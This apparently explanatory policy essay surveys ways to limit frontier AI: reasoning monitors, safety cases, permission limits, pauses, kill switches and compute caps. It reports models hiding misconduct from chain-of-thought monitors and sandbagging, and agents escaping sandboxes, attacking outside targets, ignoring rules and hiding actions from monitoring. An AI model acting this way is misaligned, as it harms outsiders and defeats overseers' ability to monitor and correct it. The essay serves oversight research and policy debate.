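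Nobody can yet give a complete account of how a frontier model reaches its answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers' tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer methods may improve on this, but interpretability is still much better at finding a particular pattern than at showing that a model contains nothing dangerous.

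### Monitoring written reasoning

People can more easily read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. This is imperfect evidence because, as the sum above shows, a model may describe its method incorrectly. But models have difficulty completing long tasks without writing anything down, and they have often written that they were about to cheat. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile".

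Monitoring the chain of thought became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test deliberately, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can hide some misconduct but doesn't establish that it does so with customers.

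Competition could make this worse. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses "looped" processing, which runs parts of the model repeatedly before it writes each token, so the model can do more of its work without putting it into words. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

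A badly designed standard for readable reasoning could make that reasoning misleading. If developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked innocent, the models might learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's training guidelines deal with this by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that reward a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A law that required readable reasoning would need a similar rule.

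### Safety cases before training or release

One way to enforce an understanding requirement is to make developers argue in writing that it is safe to proceed. Such arguments, called safety cases, were first used in industries where accidents kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

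A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot attack anyone outside the company. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the skill, that the isolated computers it runs on would contain it, or that monitors would catch it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reader can see which one fails if the evidence is weak. Resistance to retraining, as in Deep Ignorance, would be useful evidence that a model lacks certain knowledge.

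OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case under OpenAI's guidelines, and any of them could veto the run. Their performance reviews would also consider safety. The guidelines call for records that nobody can alter and for limits on how often a model may recognise a test before training has to stop.

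Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that this would be enough but thought full implementation would be a great improvement. Several vetoes are better than one, but the reviewers he and OpenAI describe all work for the company, and the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. A legal requirement should cover both and let an independent evaluator read the case and the evidence.

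OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of behaviour appear as models become more capable. A long safety case could therefore give officials more confidence than its evidence deserves. It would still be useful, because the developer would have to write down its assumptions before any accident.

### Small public "analog" models

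Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose a different way to improve understanding. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" of it, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data, distil it from the larger model, and publish its weights within one to three months. Outside researchers could then study the analog freely while the company kept its main model secret.

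They estimate that an analog of 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This would be the smallest analog allowed for a frontier model of 1.6 trillion parameters. An analog ten times larger might cost about ten times as much, which is still cheap compared with training a frontier model.

It is less clear how much researchers would learn about the original. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments on transferring internal changes between models, but the larger model in those experiments had at most about eight times as many parameters as the smaller. Under their proposal, it would have 20 to 200 times as many. They acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. This could easily include the ability to hide misconduct, which matters most here.

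Timing is another problem, because an analog published after the main model cannot inform the decision to release that model. A regulator could require the developer to give the analog to independent evaluators earlier. Publishing the analog's weights would be irreversible, so the developer should first check what dangerous knowledge the analog has inherited. The proposal would probably help general research more than decisions about any particular model.

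### The comparison with medicines

Medicines are a strong counterexample to the claim that people should understand a technology before releasing it. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces inflammation. Researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain and how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Drug regulators want trial evidence that a medicine works and is acceptably safe, but they do not insist on proof of how it works. If they had, millions of people would have gone without useful treatments.

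This evidence is good enough because medicines meet several conditions that AI systems may not.

| Condition | Typical medicine | Hosted agent that only handles refunds | Agent with wide access to a company's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same after the trial | Yes | If the provider fixes the version | Often not, since new tools change what it can do |
| Ordinary use resembles the trial | Mostly | Mostly | Much less |
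| The product cannot recognise the trial | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| One failure does limited harm | Usually | Yes, with a spending limit | No |
| Withdrawal prevents most further harm | Usually | Yes | Perhaps not, if it has already copied data or attacked others |

The comparison therefore supports releasing the refund agent without a full explanation of how it works. The shop can check the agent's payments and switch it off. Even if the agent recognised some of the tests, the spending limit caps the damage.

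The comparison with drugs does not support releasing the network agent on the same evidence. An agent might detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends, which a drug cannot do. A drug also mostly harms the people who take it, whereas an agent can attack people who never used it. If the agent's weights were openly released, nobody could withdraw it.

Medicine also shows why understanding is useful. In the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide as a safe sedative without adequately testing its effects on unborn children, and it caused severe birth defects. Trial results are a poor guide to harms that nobody measured. Understanding a mechanism can suggest where else to look for harm, which matters more for systems with more varied uses.

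### Objections to both kinds of limit

Doctors and vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that a biological filter would remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users a filtered model with access to a database of the missing knowledge, while everyone else got the model alone. Another technique can produce two models, one with the capability and one without it. Both approaches would fit tiered access well, but they don't solve the problem for open weights, where the developer cannot control who adds the database. A model that looks up virology may also be less useful to an expert than one that has learned it thoroughly.

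People who defend against hacking would have more reason to object. A model's ability to find flaws in software probably comes largely from its general programming skill, so removing that ability could ruin the model for ordinary software work. Filtering looks much more suitable for a few specialised subjects in biology and chemistry than for hacking.

The main objection to an understanding requirement is that nobody agrees on how much understanding is enough. A strict reading of the rule would ban every current frontier model. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the first threshold would concern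 whether they can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI gave no figure for how reliable the monitoring must be.

The proposal would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so the same figure can mean different things for two models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

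A regulator could avoid defining "enough" understanding by asking a narrower question, such as how often monitors catch a particular kind of sabotage. Suppose evaluators instruct a model to commit sabotage in 200 independent tasks and the monitors catch it every time. The monitors' true failure rate on such tasks could still be about 1.5%, and sabotage that a model chose on its own might look different. But two companies could run the same test, and officials could see whether results worsened from one model to the next.

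The law could then forbid a release that makes a model harder to monitor unless the developer shows that other safeguards make up for the loss. OpenAI might have met this rule by pointing to Astra's better results on alignment tests and to the monitoring it added whenever customers' agents use tools. It would also have had to show an outsider that the new monitoring catches what the old monitoring now misses.

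## Limiting what a system may do in the world

A shop that cannot explain how its refund agent works can still cap how much the agent may pay out. This is a limit on deployment, which restricts a system's uses, permissions, scale or pace, whoever its users are. There are four main kinds:

- *Staged release*: the developer lets a few people use the model for a few tasks, and adds more as it learns how the model behaves.
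- *Bans on particular uses*: the law or the provider forbids some purposes, whatever the model can do.
- *Limits on permissions*: software around the model controls whether it can reach the internet, spend money or log in to other computers.
- *Suspension or withdrawal*: the developer stops offering or using the model, by choice or by order.

Staged release can reveal faults that are too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 1 task out of 100,000. Testers who run 3,000 tasks have a 97% chance of missing the problem. If the developer then releases the model to 1,000 customers who each run 500 tasks, it can expect about five failures, and might fix the fault before a million people use the model. But somebody has to notice the failures, and the first customers suffer them. Staged release also fails if a single error would be a disaster, or if the model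 behaves well until it has wider access.

Bans on particular uses of AI are easiest to enforce against the user. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A regulator can fine an employer who does this, but the provider of a general-purpose model would find it much harder to prevent, because a model that can describe a film for a blind person can also describe a worker's face.

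### A coding agent that needs a package

A company might limit a coding agent's permissions by running it on the company's own network, with no access to the internet. If a programmer asks the agent to add a feature that requires a package (ready-made code published online by others), the company could keep that rule or relax it in several ways.

| Rule | Cost in usefulness | Gain in safety | What can still go wrong |
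|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | The agent must write the code itself or stop | It has no permitted way to send data out or attack outsiders | It can damage the company's own systems, or find a hole in the isolation |
| An internal store of approved packages | Small if the package is there; otherwise staff must check and add it | The agent still has no outside connection, and staff can exclude known malicious code | The server that fills the store is online, so a flaw in it could be a way out |
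| Downloads from one named website | Almost none for this task | The agent cannot browse, buy or log in elsewhere | A package may be malicious, and a request can carry secrets out |
| A person approves each connection | A wait every time | Someone sees the request first | Reviewers may stop reading the requests |
| Open internet, with monitoring | None | Staff may catch misuse early | Outsiders may already have been harmed |

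For most companies the internal store looks best. If the agent needs 100 packages a month and 95 are already in the store, staff have to check only the other five. Under the approval rule they would have to answer at least 100 requests, nearly all harmless, and would probably start approving them without checking.

Open web access for AI agents has already caused trouble for people uninvolved in the tests. MeriTalk (2026) describes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Agents limited to a list of permitted sites that excluded the department's website could not have done this.

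Software outside the agent has to enforce whichever rule the company picks. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer describes giving his coding agents a file of rules. One agent ignored a rule written in capitals and twice sent code to a shared repository. A read-only password for the repository would have prevented this, however the agent interpreted the rule. This is one person's experience, but it fits UK AISI's finding that Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets even after the institute had listed the only systems in scope.

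Permission limits work well in this example because the agent needs little from outside. An agent that sells insurance has to write to strangers, and one that researches a market has to read sites that nobody listed in advance. The company can still limit how many messages such an agent sends or how much it spends, but these limits only reduce the harm it could do and don't prevent it.

### What models do before anyone releases them

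The most important permissions to limit may be those that AI companies give their own agents, because these agents may work on the code that trains and monitors other models. A model deployed internally can attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It can also help build its successor. If AI systems come to do essentially all of that work, and each generation builds the next, the result is recursive self-improvement (RSI). A hidden fault in one model could then affect the next, and people would have less time to find it. A rule that applies only at release would come too late for either problem.

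Existing American law, such as California's SB 53, mostly requires information about internal use. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct a federal centre to track AI that helps build AI. The bill responds to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who asked the US government to support an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research and how people oversee it.

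Under these measures, officials would learn about a dangerous internal project but would not gain the power to stop it. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would both add that power. In November, advisers to Governor Newsom recommended that California require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

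### Promises to hold models back

Until such laws pass, limits on internal use depend largely on what developers have promised. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A good framework would require a company to have certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, and to pause if it can't provide them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided many of the gaps. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most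 used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing, and it was unclear who could make or veto those decisions.

The scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They are still useful, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise unless it is clear what would break it. Vague promises also weaken SB 53's fines for breaking a published framework, because it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues note.

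They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Two months later, Anthropic, the company with the highest score, made a more important change to its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the revised policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company has some reason to avoid stopping alone while less careful rivals continue. But if every company adopted this exception, none would have to stop in a close race, when caution matters most.

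### The pauses of 2026

Both leading companies paused some of their work later that year, though no law or published threshold clearly required it.

| Company | What stopped | Trigger | How long | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got limited access to the internet | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
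| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for its next model | No particular incident | At least six weeks | Planned for January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of some new models, and full internal use of one | Safeguards that needed more work | No fixed period | Not as of 30 November |

OpenAI's September training pause began after a model exploited a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access during training and resumed.

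Those 11 days produced repairs that might otherwise have waited. But OpenAI designed the test and decided when it had passed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

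Anthropic's delay is harder to assess. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved pre-training from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic's October prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, since it mentioned putting off pre-training for "more than a month" and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company also kept selling new models during this period, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

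These episodes suggest that the written policies are a poor guide to behaviour. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it did pause in November. The pause is reassuring about its intentions last month, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting what Anthropic will do when a competitor is ahead.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation and described Anthropic's own first steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", though safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer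 wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement begins, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would delay that point by 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both figures are maximums, because the previous model could keep doing the research during each wait.

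Two weeks is long enough for automated tests but not for a trial with people. The exemption is a more serious weakness because Anthropic decides whether its own research counts as safety or capability work, and the two can overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, improves both.

Governor Newsom's advisers recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could limit how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems. Drafters would have to decide which computing counts toward the limit, because an agent might need only a few chips to design an experiment that takes thousands to run. Companies could easily comply with a cap on the agent's own computing and barely slow down, but a cap that included every experiment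 an agent had helped design might cover nearly all their research.

Wiblin supports the plan and thinks full recursive self-improvement might be possible by next summer, a much-disputed forecast. He points out that California's legislature, which returns on 7 December, could act before Congress. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, though Wiblin thinks companies might challenge the rules in court.

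In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on the pace of development, but as of 19 November its sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has until 1 February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants incident reporting but has said the government should not hold developers back.

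### Orders to shut a model down

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their models when ordered to. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists possible triggers for such an order, including a model that conceals its capabilities or evades a shutdown order, conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage, and loss of control. The FRONTIER Act's corresponding figures are 50 deaths and $1 billion.

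A shutdown order is useful only if somebody knows which model to shut down. On the first day of the Hugging Face attack, there would have been no one to send an order to, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents. A shutdown also has to work when the model resists it, so California's advisers want companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. Wiblin describes these as kill switches that the companies' own AI systems can't compromise. Testing such a switch would mean letting a capable model attack it in a sealed environment, which is itself hazardous.

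Sudden shutdowns also hurt people who depend on the model, as happened to customers in June. The power to slow a model or remove its internet access would often be enough, and Lieu's bill sensibly includes partial measures.

Another objection, raised in The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Courts can reduce the risk of abuse. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A developer that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

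### Bans and compute caps

Some legislators would rather prevent dangerous systems from existing. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Khanna's act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, after several heads of state had jointly called for control of frontier models.

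A ban needs a limit that a company can recognise before exceeding it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes two such limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. No model that had used more than 10^27 operations in total could produce output, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second. To help enforce both limits, chips could contain hardware that reports their location, connects only to approved chips, or stops working unless a regulator keeps renewing a licence.

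Compute is easier to count than intelligence, but a fixed cap becomes looser as developers find ways to do more with less. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today and the factor is g, then after t years it takes

C = 10^27 / g^t

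After two years, this is about 1.1 × 10^26 operations if g is 3, and about 2.8 × 10^23 if g is 60. The second figure is far below even the European threshold. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, restrict the research that makes training more efficient, or both. Aguirre accepts that a lower cap might become necessary and that compute might eventually stop being a useful measure.

### How anyone would check

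Barnett describes how governments could verify a cap on training. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the few factories that make them, and monitor whether the chips are training models or running them. Rival states would inspect each other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

The plan depends on acting before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few, so once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch small clusters too. Deleting the model would not solve this, because its owner could not prove to a rival that no copies remained. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable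 drive.

Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden work. Several have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at power plants since 1978. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none has done so. Scher also suggests having AI systems read companies' code and report only violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets.

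The greatest weakness is that small experiments are hard to detect. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known models using the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

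Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Their case for tracking chips is convincing even for readers who don't want a halt, because tracking costs little now and would be difficult after the chips have spread. The case for policing research is much weaker. Policing could involve interviewing scientists, monitoring their computers and even giving them lie-detector tests, which Scher admits have not been shown to be reliable. Most people would accept this only if they already believed the danger was extreme.

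### Objections and replies

Many of these limits are hard to define for a general-purpose system. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI) or loss of control. It compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, whose key terms were still not settled four years later. The lack of definitions is a strong objection to limits on pace and to bans on "superintelligence". It hardly applies to permissions, since a network administrator can state exactly which sites an agent may reach. Legislators could therefore require secure permissions inside AI companies now, while researchers work on measuring RSI.

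Competitors may also ignore the limits. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, Common Dreams reports. That fear is a reasonable objection to a long halt by one country, but it is less persuasive against an 11-day pause to repair a sandbox or against keeping agents off the internet during training, because a company that loses control of its models or has its weights stolen also loses its lead. For longer limits, Barnett proposes an agreement between the United States and China that each could verify. Neither government has come close to accepting the inspections this would require.

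Delay can also lead to deaths, as Amodei himself points out. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose a future model would lead to a cure for a disease that kills 500,000 people a year. If a six-week delay in training the model postponed the cure by six weeks, about 58,000 more people would die. A supporter of the delay could reply that it would save as many lives on average if it reduced by about 1 in 140,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people. Nobody can estimate such a small change in risk, so this comparison doesn't show whether the delay is justified.

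A short pause on releasing new models is easier to defend than a permanent ban on more capable systems. Researchers can keep using existing models during a pause, and a cure also has to pass clinical trials, so the pause would probably delay it by less than six weeks. A permanent ban could lead to far more deaths, so its supporters need correspondingly stronger evidence of the danger. Permission limits may do the least harm. A medical research agent that can read journals and run simulations, but needs a scientist's approval to order materials, could still do most of its work.
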